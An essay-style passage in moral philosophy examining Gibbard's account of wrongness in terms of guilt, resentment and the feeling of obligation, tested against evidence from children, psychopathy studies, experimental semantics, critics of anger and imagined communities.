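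Darwall doesn't discuss this case, and what his account implies about it depends on whether the father's love for his daughter justified saving her or only excused it. If his love gave him sufficient reason to save her, it was a justification, and he did nothing wrong. If it only made the right act too hard for him, it was an excuse, and he did wrong without being to blame. Testing the second answer requires imagining a father who saves his daughter without that excuse, perhaps one who cares little for her and simply wants the group to die. He might well be blameworthy, but it is unclear how much this shows about the loving father. Nye's analysis has the advantage of letting Gibbard describe the case directly as he sees it. However, it doesn't explain why the father should not be blamed afterwards, and Gibbard says that this needs more investigation.

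### What remains of the 1990 account

Gibbard no longer defines wrongness by apt guilt and resentment, although that is the formula people most often attribute to him. He now defines it by the feeling of obligation. Guilt and resentment can still define blame, as they did in 1990, and Gibbard still expects them to be apt by default when someone does what they should have felt obligated not to do.

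Much of the rest of the theory stays the same. Gibbard still marks off narrow morality by norms for a particular kind of feeling, and he remains an expressivist about what it is to think a feeling apt. The model of facts and norms works as before, except that whether an act is wrong according to a complete system of norms now depends on what the system requires people to feel before they act. Gibbard also thinks he can keep nearly everything Darwall says about other moral ideas, such as the idea of acts that are morally best but not required, by basing these ideas on Nye's definition of wrongness.

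## Do people judge acts wrong without feeling guilt or anger?

In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), the philosopher Shaun Nichols uses children's moral judgments to object to Gibbard. In Harold's summary, children judge acts morally wrong long before they acquire the concept of guilt, so those judgments can't be about whether guilt is appropriate. A three-year-old, for example, can insist that it is wrong to hit people but probably can't explain what guilt is. In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, Nichols argues more generally that recent theories basing moral judgment on feelings avoid the objections that defeated earlier ones, but make moral judgment far too complex to be what people ordinarily do.

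A person can be without guilt in several ways. Suppose Ella takes another child's biscuit. She may feel no guilt about it. She may also lack the concept of guilt, in which case she couldn't say what guilt is or what brings it on. Or she may not accept any norm that makes guilt apt for taking people's biscuits.

Gibbard's theory allows for a child who feels nothing, just as it allows for the retired detective, who also feels nothing. Ella would be a direct counterexample only if she judged that taking the biscuit was wrong but accepted no norms for guilt or anger about it. Lacking the concept of guilt or anger matters indirectly, because it is hard to see how she could think a feeling is called for if she had no way of thinking about that feeling.

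### What young children know about rules and about guilt

Nichols's evidence that young children make moral judgments comes from a method the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed in the 1970s. An interviewer describes a child breaking a rule and asks how bad this was, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it or if there were no such rule. People who think the act would still be wrong are treating the rule as moral in Turiel's sense, while those who think permission would make it all right are treating the rule as conventional. According to Levy's review of *Sentimental Rules*, children accept talking in class if the authorities permit it. But they deny that a teacher could make it all right to hurt someone.

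In a 1981 study, Judith Smetana put questions of this kind to 44 preschool children, aged from two and a half to nearly five. She showed them pictures of nursery misdeeds, such as hitting another child or not sitting on the rug at story time. The children thought acts like hitting were more serious and deserved more punishment than acts like not sitting on the rug, and they tended to say that acts like hitting would be wrong even without a rule. Later studies found much the same pattern in many countries and religions, in children as young as three and a half. Holton (2009) notes in *Moral Judgement and Motivation* that autistic children also distinguish the two kinds of rule, although they often have trouble working out what other people believe.

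Children seem to learn about guilt after they learn that some acts are wrong. In 1987 Paul Harris and colleagues reported asking English and Dutch children to describe situations that would cause various emotions. Five-year-olds could do this for anger and fear, but children could not do it for guilt until about seven. In 1988 Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian published a study in which they told children of four, six and eight about a child who steals sweets, and asked how the thief felt. Most four-year-olds said he felt good because he had got the sweets. Most eight-year-olds said he felt bad because he had done something wrong. Psychologists call a wrongdoer who feels good a "happy victimizer". The younger children usually know that the thief shouldn't have stolen.

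But these children were predicting what a thief would feel, not saying what he ought to feel. An adult can believe that a con man feels no guilt but should. Likewise, a four-year-old who says the thief is happy might accept a norm by which he should feel bad. In 2003 Monika Keller and colleagues found that German and Portuguese children mentioned bad feelings more often when they imagined doing the deed themselves, so some answers about the thief may only show what children expect of thieves. To find out which norms children accept, an interviewer would have to ask whether the thief should feel good about the sweets.

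The study by Harris and colleagues is better evidence for Nichols, because a child who can't say when people feel guilty can hardly have views about when guilt is apt. But she may lack little more than the word "guilty". She might think that someone who hits should "be sorry" or "feel bad about it", and mean roughly what an adult means by guilt.

Toddlers already do some of what guilt makes people do. In a study published in 1993, Karen Barrett and colleagues gave two-year-olds a doll whose leg was rigged to fall off during play. Some of the children then kept away from the experimenter, while others tried to mend the doll and told her what had happened. Since Gibbard identifies guilt by its causes and effects, he could say that the children who tried to mend the doll felt something like guilt. That would show at most that they had internalized a norm for guilt, not that they accepted one.

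### Are the children making moral judgments?

Justin D'Arms defended theories like Gibbard's against Nichols. In *Sentiment, intention, and disagreement*, Nichols reports D'Arms's view that children lack moral concepts despite their "partial facility with moral language". On this view, a child who says that hitting is wrong is like a child who calls her widowed aunt a widow because the aunt is old and lives alone. She applies the word to the right person without knowing what it means.

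This reply needs support beyond the fact that children don't understand guilt, and there is some independent evidence for it. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) studied how children between four and eight judge people whose intentions don't match the outcome, such as someone who does harm by accident. As children get older, their judgments depend more on intention and less on outcome, so younger children are readier than adults to condemn someone for an accident. A child who condemns a boy for a pure accident isn't yet asking quite the same question as an adult who asks whether he did wrong.

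The same study found that children start to rely on intentions earlier when they say how naughty someone was than when they say how much punishment he deserves. This is less convenient for Gibbard, because if judging an act wrong meant judging that it deserves blame, one might expect both kinds of answer to change together. Gibbard can reply that punishment is different from blame. A child might think that nobody should be angry with a boy who broke a toy by accident, and still think that the boy should lose his turn so that he takes more care.

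Young children might also be judging that hitting is bad rather than wrong. Levy points out that it is better for a cat to kill a mouse quickly than slowly, although we don't think a cat that kills slowly does something wrong. He suggests that "wrong" may combine the ideas of badness and blameworthiness. A punch hurts just as much when the teacher allows it, so a child who understood only that pain is bad could still tell Turiel's interviewer that permission makes no difference.

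Nichols uses a similar distinction against the psychologist James Blair, who explained moral judgment by an aversion to other people's distress. According to Holton, Nichols objects that this account doesn't distinguish the bad from the wrong. Nichols's own theory therefore adds a set of rules that forbid certain acts, and feelings make some of these rules seem more important than others. Reichlin, in *The Neosentimentalist Argument Against Moral Rationalism*, explains that the rules are needed because natural disasters and painful medical treatment upset people much as cruelty does, but people don't conclude that anyone has done wrong.

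A simple experiment could help show what children mean by "wrong". An interviewer could describe a boy who pushes a girl over and a branch that falls on her, and ask whether each did something wrong. A child who said yes about both would probably mean only that the girl got hurt. A child who said yes only about the boy would have a concept closer to an adult's, which would strengthen Nichols's objection.

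Passing Turiel's test is weak evidence of moral judgment in any case, partly because of Nichols's own work. In his experiments for *Norms with feeling*, people considered a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water and then drinks it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, which is the "moral" answer, although the act is merely disgusting. Reichlin remarks that common sense clearly distinguishes disgusting acts from immoral ones. If adults can give the moral answer without making a moral judgment, four-year-olds can too.

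### Norms for anger might come first

Gibbard could also accept that young children make moral judgments. According to Harold, Gibbard's reply to Nichols in *Moral feelings and moral concepts* (2006) works partly by emphasizing outrage more and guilt less. This fits Harris and colleagues' finding that the five-year-olds who couldn't describe guilt did know what makes people angry. Ella may think that other people should be cross with a boy who hits, even if she is too young to think that he should feel guilty.

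Greenspan describes how a child might come to think this. When a girl hurts her brother, her parents make a show of anger, point out how much he is suffering and tell her she is a bad girl. Greenspan argues that parents teach moral words, rules and feelings at about the same time. If so, Ella learns what "wrong" means partly by learning what makes her parents angry. She may take longer to learn that she is supposed to feel bad about the same things.

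Gibbard's idea that guilt placates anger gives a reason why norms for guilt would follow norms for anger. Sedgwick (2008), in *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation*, quotes Gibbard's warning that two people can expect trouble when one resents an act and the other feels no guilt about it. A child who learned only when to be angry would often run into such trouble, and would have good reason to learn when to feel guilty.

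This reply makes a child's judgment simpler than an adult's, since she accepts norms for only one of the feelings in Gibbard's formula. It also requires her to think that even someone who saw the punch and lost nothing by it should be angry. Small children get angry about bedtime or food they dislike, and they know that other children do too, but that isn't enough for Gibbard's account.

An interviewer could ask four-year-olds whether such an onlooker should be cross about the punch, and whether the onlooker should also be cross with a child who leaves the rug at story time. If they said yes about the punch and no about the rug, the result would fit Gibbard's reply. It wouldn't prove the reply, because the children might think anger makes sense only because they already think the punch was wrong. It would be more informative if children firmly called the punch wrong but saw no reason for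 anyone to be cross or sorry, even after the interviewer made sure they understood the question. Nichols would then have the counterexample he wants.

Gibbard's later definition explains wrongness by the feeling of obligation, so the relevant evidence is instead about when children understand the feeling that one mustn't do something. Greenspan thinks that "Mustn't do that" starts out as "Don't!" with a hint that the parent will get angry. A three-year-old may know the feeling of wanting a biscuit and feeling that she mustn't take it. But to judge that it would be wrong for another child to take it, she would have to accept a norm that requires that child to feel the same. It is unclear whether this is any easier for her than understanding guilt.

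### Psychopathy

Some adults know what guilt is but seem to feel little or none. Researchers usually assess psychopathy, a personality disorder, with a checklist devised by the psychologist Robert Hare that includes lack of remorse or guilt, callousness, lying and impulsive behavior. Many people with psychopathy nevertheless readily say that theft and murder are wrong.

In a study published in 1995, Blair put Turiel's kind of questions to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The other offenders distinguished moral from conventional rules, as children do, but the psychopaths largely failed to. They treated conventions as moral rules, saying that conventional misdeeds would be wrong even if they were permitted, though Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions. They were also less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim when explaining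 why an act was wrong. According to Holton's notes, psychopaths usually class all wrongs as conventional but sometimes, "disconcertingly", class them all as moral.

Blair suspected that the men wanted to seem reformed. A patient who hopes to be released has a reason to condemn whatever the interviewer mentions. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Kent Kiehl and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the philosopher who had criticized Gibbard's theory, published a study in which this tactic would fail. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of misdeeds and asked them to sort it into moral and conventional violations. They told the prisoners that half the misdeeds were of each kind, so anyone who called everything morally wrong would misclassify half the list.

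With this forced choice, a prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the misdeeds, but some components of the score did, as did intelligence. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

The new task also tests a different kind of knowledge. Blair asked each man for his own verdict, which he might not give honestly. The forced-choice task has correct answers, and a prisoner can find them by working out what other people think. Similarly, an atheist can sort foods into those a religion forbids and those it allows without thinking it wrong to eat any of them. So the 2012 study is good evidence that psychopaths know which acts people regard as moral wrongs, but it leaves open whether psychopaths themselves regard those acts as wrong. Blair's study doesn't settle this either, since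 he tested only ten psychopaths and they had a motive to pretend.

Larger samples give little support to the idea that psychopaths have a striking defect in moral judgment. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies of more than 4,000 people and found that psychopathic traits were only weakly related to unusual moral judgments. But many of these studies asked people what to do in a moral dilemma. Someone could give the usual answer while accepting no norms for guilt or anger, and the studies were not designed to detect this.

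Reichlin argues that psychopaths do not make real moral judgments and only quote rules that other people accept. On this view, a psychopath who calls theft wrong means something like "Theft is what people call wrong". Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, reports a similar remark by the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley that psychopaths can say the words without understanding them. Part of Reichlin's evidence is that psychopaths don't properly distinguish moral from conventional rules, but the 2012 study made this much less certain. Nichols counts their judgments as genuine because most people do. That is not a strong reason, since most people have never had to decide what a psychopath means by "wrong".

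This reply could also protect Gibbard's theory from any counterexample if his defenders treated every moral judgment by a person without guilt as a quotation. To avoid this, they need a way of recognizing quotations that doesn't depend on whether the speaker feels guilt.

On Gibbard's account, accepting a norm requires both avowing it and being governed by it. Psychopaths readily avow moral norms, at least when someone is assessing them, but it is harder to tell whether those norms influence what they do and feel. A prisoner who is furious with a cellmate for stealing his radio may be angry only because he lost the radio. His anger would be better evidence that a norm against stealing governs him if the cellmate had robbed a stranger and the prisoner had nothing to gain by objecting.

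Researchers could also ask prisoners, anonymously, whether a person who did a certain thing ought to feel guilty, and include some unfamiliar cases that they haven't been taught how to judge. A prisoner who said "I ought to feel guilty about it, but I don't" would be much like the detective and would not threaten Gibbard's view. A prisoner who judged the new cases as confidently as anyone else, but denied that guilt or anger was ever called for, would be a serious problem for it. So would one who sincerely avowed norms for guilt that never influenced him, since he would be a real version of Sinnott-Armstrong's man with the unreported betting income.

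People who suffer brain injuries as adults have usually had years of ordinary moral feeling. Reichlin discusses patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is important for emotion. Some philosophers think these patients still judge acts wrong but that their judgments no longer motivate them. People who have had frontal damage from birth, by contrast, never acquire the capacity for moral judgment. If this is right, people may need feelings to learn moral norms but not to apply them afterwards.

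*Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (Eggers 2022) finds no compelling evidence that emotions are necessary for moral judgment. Gibbard could accept that result, which is mainly a problem for philosophers who think that a moral judgment consists of an emotion. People who reject guilt on reflection challenge his view more than people who merely don't feel it.

### Does it sound odd to call an act wrong and not disapprove of it?

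Sedgwick imagines a woman who calls an act wrong but says she doesn't care at all whether she or anyone else does it. Sedgwick thinks most people would doubt that she was sincere. If so, this may be because moral words express an attitude, as expressivists claim.

G. E. Moore noticed that it is very odd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that saying that it is raining expresses the belief that it is. If calling something "wrong" expresses disapproval in the same way, then "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound just as odd. In 2014 the philosopher Jack Woods argued that sentences like the one about murder are generally acceptable, and that this is a major problem for expressivism.

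Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, tested this on English speakers recruited online. Each person read 16 sentences and said whether each one made sense. Some were about the speaker ("Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it") and others were about someone else ("Murder is wrong but Bill doesn't disapprove of it"). Matching sentences used "think that it is wrong" in place of "disapprove of it". The sentences also mentioned eating meat, volunteering and "what she did", so that the answers wouldn't depend only on what people thought of murder.

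A preliminary study found that "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong" sounds about as bad as the same sentence with "common" in place of "wrong". The main studies then compared "think" with "disapprove", with some extra words in the second and third:

| Study | Words added | People recruited | People analyzed | How people judged "wrong but I don't disapprove" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
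| 1 | None | 80 | 48 | Made sense about half the time |
| 2 | "under any circumstance" | 100 | 53 | Made sense less than half the time |
| 3 | "that's my opinion" | 60 | 54 | Made sense less than half the time |

In all three studies, people were less willing to accept the disapproval sentences about the speaker than those about someone else, so people do hear some clash. But the clash was weaker than with "think", as Woods would expect.

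The words "that's my opinion" were meant to rule out one explanation of the weaker clash. Someone who says that murder is wrong may be reporting what society thinks, in which case he can consistently add that he doesn't disapprove. The clash was stronger in the third study than in the first, so some people had probably read the sentences this way. Adding "under any circumstance" made no clear difference compared with the first study. Woods had already objected that if people can easily take "Murder is wrong" as a report of what society thinks, they should also be able to make sense of "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong", and mostly they can't.

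Soria-Ruiz and Franzén's exclusion rule may exaggerate the difference between "think" and "disapprove". In the main studies they excluded anyone who accepted more than half of the "think" sentences about the speaker, or rejected more than half of those about someone else. This removed 32 of the 80 people in the first study and 47 of the 100 in the second. People had to hear a fairly clear clash with "think" to be included, but not with "disapprove", so some of the difference would appear even if the two clashes were equally strong in the population. The clash with "disapprove" is harder to explain this way, though people who notice one kind of clash may be better at noticing the other.

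These results bear more directly on Blackburn's expressivism than on Gibbard's. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén acknowledge this when they say they are testing theories on which "wrong" expresses disapproval. Gibbard disapproved of long hair without judging it wrong, and the detective might say that reading the letters was wrong although it no longer bothers her. "Disapprove" is also ambiguous. If someone takes it to mean "judge to be wrong", the sentence sounds odd for the same reason as the one with "think", and its oddness is not evidence about feelings.

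Similar experiments could use sentences that fit Gibbard's theory more closely. "What she did was wrong, but I don't feel angry about it" should sound fine, because he doesn't require the speaker to feel anything. "What she did was wrong and she had no excuse, but nobody should feel guilty or angry about it" should sound odd. To test the 2022 definition, the second sentence could be "What she did was wrong, but there was no need for her to feel that she mustn't do it". If most people found these last two sentences sensible, Gibbard would have to explain how people could call an act wrong while openly rejecting the norms he thinks they are expressing.

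## Could moral judgment rest on something other than guilt and resentment?

Some philosophers have come close to saying that an act can be wrong even if nobody should feel guilty or angry about it. If they understand what they are saying, people can judge acts wrong without accepting the norms that Gibbard describes. According to Harold, Blackburn argues that a person can always reject guilt and shame on moral grounds. A reformer might say, for instance, that it is cruel to teach a child guilt.

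That remark alone does not count against Gibbard's view, because a feeling can be apt and still do harm. A man's outrage at bullying, for example, can be apt even if it only depresses him. *Aptness Isn't Enough* makes this kind of case for abandoning anger. The reformer is a problem for Gibbard's view only if she says that guilt is never apt and still calls acts wrong.

### Morality without guilt

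The American philosopher Gilbert Harman seems to take this position in "Guilt-Free Morality" (2009). He describes admirable people who never feel guilty. When they make a moral mistake, they regret it, apologize, try to make amends and sincerely promise not to do it again. In Harman's view, guilt is not "reasonable, appropriate, or warranted" for people who have enough motivation to act morally without it. Suppose one of these people takes a colleague's bicycle without asking and bends a wheel. She says she was wrong to take it and pays for a new wheel, but she thinks it would be a mistake to feel guilty. On Gibbard's 1990 account she seems to contradict herself, yet her view is easy to understand.

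Mason doubts that Harman is rejecting the kind of guilt in Mason's analysis. That guilt moves people to make amends and is milder than the kind Harman has in mind, which involves humiliation and self-punishment. If the woman can't stop thinking about the bicycle until she has set things right, what Harman calls her regret may be guilt.

But Harman also says that good people will make amends without "feeling or pretending to feel guilt", which suggests that he rejects even this milder feeling. Mason answers that amends do much less good without the feeling. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how people come to trust one another again, and Harman could be mistaken about that and still know what "wrong" means.

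Mason can reply that his analysis is partly a proposal about which concept to use. It has to fit most of what people infer when they call an act wrong, such as that the person who did it has some reason to make amends, and it should also give them a concept worth keeping. On this view, someone who calls acts wrong but rejects guilt altogether is either using a different concept or confused about this one, and Mason thinks that even careful philosophers can make such mistakes. Gibbard can use only part of this reply, because his subject is everyday normative thought, and the woman with the bicycle looks like an example of it.

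Gibbard can draw a better answer from Harman's own reason for rejecting guilt, which is that guilt is out of place in people who would act well without it. A climber who avoids loose rock out of habit doesn't need fear, but fear would still be apt because the rock is dangerous. Similarly, the woman's good motives may show that she doesn't need guilt, but they hardly show that taking the bicycle doesn't merit it.

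She may also accept other norms in Gibbard's theory, such as that anyone who hears about the bicycle should be angry with her, and that before she took it she should have felt that she mustn't. On Gibbard's 2022 definition, the second thought is enough for a moral judgment. Harman might distrust the feeling that one mustn't do something too, since Nye describes it as tinged with guilt. Perhaps Harman's admirable people leave bicycles alone simply because they care about their colleagues. If they also thought that nobody need ever feel obligated, Gibbard would have to deny that they judge anything wrong, which would be hard to believe of people who apologize for their moral mistakes.

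### Patience instead of anger

In *Anger and moral judgment*, Pettigrove and Tanaka (2014) argue that philosophers who connect moral judgment with anger overlook patience. They draw on the eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva, the early Christian monk John Cassian and the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who all counted patience as a mark of moral maturity. Patient people can judge certain acts wrong without feeling anger at them or planning to feel it. The point applies to Gibbard, who for a time described judging an act wrong in terms of planning to resent it.

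A patient person can pose a problem for Gibbard even if they never call anger inappropriate. In *The Moral Necessity of Anger*, Thomason explains that Pettigrove and Tanaka distinguish warranted anger, which is intelligible or perhaps permissible, from necessary anger. Suppose a monk says of someone who stole his bread, "He was wrong to take it, and anyone may be angry about it, but nobody has to be." If judging an act wrong means accepting norms that require anger, the monk hasn't judged the theft wrong, even though he calls it wrong.

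Gibbard can reply that the norms concern what to feel from a particular standpoint. In *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, Björnsson and McPherson describe the standpoint for resentment, on his view, as that of someone who is fully but impartially engaged. A monk who has trained himself to take losses lightly has partly withdrawn from that standpoint, much like a nurse who can't let herself get angry with every violent patient. He could still think the theft calls for anger from anyone who has not withdrawn. He may also think the thief ought to feel guilty, since people who patiently forgive a thief often hope he will repent.

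Mason's reply concerns what these thinkers mean by anger. Pettigrove and Tanaka describe it as a desire to lash out and see the other person suffer pain or disgrace. Cassian and Śāntideva can condemn that desire without condemning resentment and indignation in Mason's sense, which seek amends. Pettigrove and Tanaka also say that Cassian and Śāntideva can tell which acts require expiation, which suggests that Cassian and Śāntideva expect offenders to make up for what they did. Thomason similarly defends anger as a protest against ill will, and thinks the wish for payback may only be a common way of coping with having felt powerless.

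This reply suits Mason better than Gibbard, who identified anger partly by the very urge to hit back that Cassian and Śāntideva condemn. Gibbard would need to say that the anger in his theory is a feeling that presses an offender to make amends and dies down once the offender does. He already says part of this when he claims that guilt placates anger.

Whether Śāntideva's rejection of anger threatens Gibbard's view also depends on his reasons for it. He argues that people who harm us are moved by causes, just as a storm is, so we have no more reason to be angry with them than with a storm that damages a house. Bommarito (2011), in *Bile & Bodhisattvas*, objects to this comparison and suggests reading the argument as practical advice instead. Advice on how to stop being angry leaves open whether the anger was apt, so on this reading Śāntideva's argument does not threaten Gibbard's view.

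*Goodness as preventing suffering* (2015) interprets Śāntideva literally as a hard determinist who denies that people are morally responsible for what they do. On that view, everyone always has an excuse. Darwall's formula is compatible with this, because it concerns only what would be blameworthy without an excuse. Śāntideva could therefore say that theft is wrong without blaming any thief. But he would have to make sense of what people would deserve if they were responsible for their acts, and he may think that there could be no such people.

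Thomason goes further than Gibbard needs to. She holds that nobody can properly recognize wrongdoing without being liable to anger, even if they don't always feel it. Critics of anger often answer by citing Martin Luther King Jr. as someone who overcame it. She replies that King and Śāntideva both saw wrongdoers as caught up in larger forces, so the critics can't assume that either of them made the same moral judgments as the rest of us. This is hard to accept about King, because when he said that segregation was wrong, he was contradicting the people who said that it wasn't. Thomason also observes that King called nonviolent resistance "strongly aggressive spiritually" and urged Black Americans to stay "maladjusted" to segregation. This is more helpful to Gibbard, since King may have rejected hatred and violence while thinking that indignation was called for.

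The critics of anger therefore show that people can judge acts wrong without wanting anyone to suffer for them. It is much less clear that any of them reject every feeling in Gibbard's theory, since someone who thinks nobody should ever be angry can still think that a person tempted to steal ought to feel that he mustn't.

### A community that has shame and contempt instead

A single critic of guilt who still calls acts wrong may be confused, or may be borrowing moral words from neighbors who accept norms for guilt. Neither explanation works for a whole community that connects "wrong" with other feelings.

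Philosophers first used imaginary communities to argue for views like Gibbard's. Björnsson and McPherson retell R. M. Hare's story of missionaries among cannibals who use a word to commend things, as we use "good", but apply it to acts of violence and cruelty. Hare thought the missionaries should translate the word as "good" and conclude that they and the cannibals disagree about what is good. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later devised subtler cases, set on a planet called Moral Twin Earth. These cases suggest that moral words get their meaning from how people use them to guide and criticize, since the meaning seems to stay the same when the acts they apply to change. In 2008 David Merli used the same method to argue against such views, keeping the acts the same but changing the emotions.

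In the version that Mason calls Conative Moral Twin Earth, the people of another planet use "wrong" much as we do when they criticize one another and decide what to do. They apply it to roughly the same acts and argue about the same hard cases. But they connect it with shame and contempt instead of guilt and resentment. ("Conative" describes states of mind that move people to act.) Suppose a visitor from Earth and one of these twins hear about the man who read his friend's letters. The visitor says that it was wrong. The twin, who thinks that friends should have no secrets, says that it wasn't. One can argue from their conversation against any theory like Gibbard's:

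1. The visitor and the twin really disagree.
2. They really disagree only if they use "wrong" to express the same concept.
3. So they use it to express the same concept.
4. An account in terms of guilt and resentment is not correct for the twin's concept.
5. So it is not correct for the visitor's concept either.

Mason answers that there may be no such planet. When people on Earth call an act wrong, they normally imply that whoever did it has some reason to make amends. Shame moves people to hide and perhaps, in the long run, to improve themselves, while contempt moves people to keep their distance. The twins would therefore stop associating with the man who read the letters, and he would stay out of sight or resolve to be more discreet. Nobody would especially expect him to repair anything, so the twins' word for this kind of criticism would be closer in meaning to "contemptible" than to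 "wrong".

The twins might have customs that make up for this. Perhaps a disgraced person can recover his standing only by repairing the damage, so shame drives the man to apologize to his friend, and the contempt ends when the friend accepts. The twins' word would then work much as ours does. But their shame would also be very nearly guilt as Gibbard describes it, since it would be a painful feeling about something one has done, and it would lead to amends that end other people's hostility. The more the twins use their word as we use ours, the harder it is to be sure that their feelings are different.

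Björnsson and McPherson accept that guilt and resentment could play some part on the planet. They only need the link to be too weak to define the word. They think the case only has to be "not obviously impossible" to count against a claim about meaning.

Mason also denies that people must share a concept to disagree. In a society that prizes honor, a man may call a duel honorable while a foreigner calls it morally wrong. They use different concepts but still disagree about whether to fight the duel. The visitor and the twin might similarly disagree about whether to read the letters.

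This second answer doesn't cover every case. Suppose the twin thinks that reading the letters wasn't wrong but was foolish, because people who pry find out things they would rather not know. He and the visitor then agree about what to do but still seem to disagree about whether the man did wrong. They don't disagree about what to feel either, because one person could consistently require guilt and resentment, as the visitor does, and decline to require shame and contempt, as the twin does. Björnsson and McPherson complain that expressivists change the subject when they turn from what is wrong to what to do, and here the complaint seems fair.

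Björnsson and McPherson also imagine a society that is harder for Gibbard to account for than the twins. Its members use "wrong" as we do but have no special interest in punishing wrongdoers, whether with anger, contempt or otherwise. They plan to prevent wrong acts by deciding not to do them and, often, by describing the consequences to others, such as that people will be less willing to cooperate with them. Gibbard can't say that these people have guilt under another name, because there is no hostility for it to placate. His 2022 definition could still apply to them if they feel that they mustn't do what they call wrong. If they merely decide against it, as one decides against a bad investment, translating their word as "wrong" is less convincing, though Björnsson and McPherson think it would be correct.

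Their own solution is to give up the idea that every judgment of wrongness involves the same attitude. They suggest that someone who judges an act wrong typically has an aversion to it, accepts that it is wrong instead of merely having that impression, and is ready to argue with people who disagree. She thinks that the act harms someone or crosses a boundary on which cooperation depends, and she is disposed to some hostility toward whoever does it. These features tend to support one another, since hostility toward people who threaten cooperation helps to protect it. We count an unusual judgment as moral if it is close enough to the typical case that moral argument might bring the two sides together. The twins pass this test easily, but people who sorted acts into "wrong" and "not wrong" out of curiosity, and had never cared whether anyone did them, would fail it.

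If this is right, guilt and resentment help explain why people on Earth have the concept of wrongness, but a community could have the concept without those feelings. Gibbard can resist this conclusion as long as the twins' feelings function as guilt and resentment do. He can't give that reply for people who only want to prevent wrong acts, so to include them he has to rely on the feeling of obligation.

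### Shame and guilt in ancient Greece

The thought experiment assumes that guilt and shame are separate feelings, so that a community could build its morality on either. Bernard Williams doubted that every culture separates them. Harcourt (2023) explains in *Shame, Guilt, and the “Morality System”* that Williams thought the ancient Greeks lacked the distinction, not that they favored shame over guilt. The Greek word *aidos* overlaps with "shame" but can't mean quite the same thing, and an emotion that is not clearly shame or guilt could regulate people's lives.

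Harcourt thinks that guilt and shame are distinct but that philosophers exaggerate the contrast. Williams, for example, connected shame especially closely with being seen. Harcourt imagines taking one last trip on a Venetian water bus after his pass has expired. He keeps wondering whether each person who boards is an inspector, and gives no thought to the other passengers or the company's finances. Yet he insists that he feels guilt, not just fear of getting caught. Conversely, a student who cheats in an exam has something to be ashamed of even if nobody sees her.

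The water-bus passenger is also a problem for Mason's reply to the thought experiment, because the passenger is thinking about exposure rather than amends. A student who is ashamed of cheating, by contrast, might well go to her teacher and offer to retake the exam. Mason describes what guilt and shame typically make people do, so a few exceptions don't refute him, but they make it easier to imagine twins whose shame leads them to apologize.

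In Sophocles' play, Ajax slaughters a flock of sheep under the delusion that he is taking revenge on his fellow warriors, who have slighted him. He can't bear to face his father and kills himself. Harcourt takes him to be ashamed above all of his folly, and points out that neither suffering a delusion nor making a fool of oneself is a moral failing. Someone can feel the same kind of shame after performing badly in a race.

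If people feel the same way about crimes, blunders and lost races, norms for that feeling won't distinguish wrong acts from blunders or defeats. Gibbard could conclude that people who had only this feeling had plenty of wide morality but no concept quite like our concept of wrongness. Williams might have welcomed that conclusion, since he regarded what he called the morality system, with its special concern for obligation and responsibility, as only one form of ethical life. The conclusion would restrict Gibbard's theory to people who at least roughly distinguish guilt from shame. It would also mean that a translator who has a Greek warrior call something "morally wrong" is sometimes attributing to him a thought he didn't have.

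### Sorting attitudes without naming an emotion

Harold thinks the objections to guilt and anger are serious enough that it is worth trying to explain moral judgment without those emotions. An expressivist who drops them still has to say how judging an act wrong differs from judging a poem bad, since both judgments express attitudes. Harold proposes distinguishing the two by what should happen when a person disapproves of her own attitude.

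Harold describes a character, Adam, who judges that torture is always wrong. Adam also disapproves of attitudes that allow no exceptions even when complying with them makes things worse. When he comes to believe that torture sometimes has better consequences than the alternatives, he finds that he disapproves of his own condemnation of it. Harold thinks Adam should give up the condemnation.

Another character, Betty, has read both John Milton and his contemporary John Ogilby, and judges Ogilby the better writer. She then reads David Hume's essay on taste, which persuades her to consult literary experts, and she discovers that they all prefer Milton. She now disapproves of her admiration for Ogilby because it doesn't fit the kind of reader she wants to be. But Harold says she doesn't have to give up her admiration.

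Harold borrows a notation from Blackburn in which B! stands for disapproval and H! for approval. Adam starts out disapproving of torture, B!(torture), and disapproving of that disapproval, B!(B!(torture)). He should drop B!(torture). Betty starts out approving of Ogilby, H!(Ogilby), and disapproving of that approval, B!(H!(Ogilby)). She may keep both attitudes. Harold calls Adam's attitude to torture compliant and Betty's attitude to Ogilby recalcitrant. By "recalcitrant" he means that a person may reasonably keep the attitude, whereas a recalcitrant emotion, such as guilt about the broken lamp, merely persists.

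He explains the difference by the role of first-hand experience. Someone who has never seen a photograph of the torture at Abu Ghraib prison can justifiably condemn it, but someone who has never heard Wagner's operas can't justifiably call them worthless. A friend's word may be reason enough to think a painting is beautiful, until you see it and find it ugly. In morality, experience doesn't have the same power to override other reasons.

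Harold's verdicts on the two examples are doubtful. Many people in Adam's position would keep the condemnation and decide that the principle was flawed. Harold thinks the higher-order attitude should take precedence because it better reflects who Adam is. But he concedes in a note that a large body of settled beliefs might outweigh a single higher-order belief. If settled moral convictions can likewise outweigh a higher-order attitude, moral attitudes are only sometimes compliant.

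Betty's case depends on whether she is keeping a liking or a judgment. She can go on enjoying Ogilby more, but Harold distinguishes attitudes from mere likings. If she judges that Ogilby is the better writer, it is hard to see how she can stand by that while accepting that the people best placed to judge prefer Milton. It would be more natural for her to say that Milton is better but she likes Ogilby more. Harold suggests that she may give some weight to the ideal and some to her own reading. That seems a better reason for her to become less sure about the two poets than to leave her verdict unchanged.

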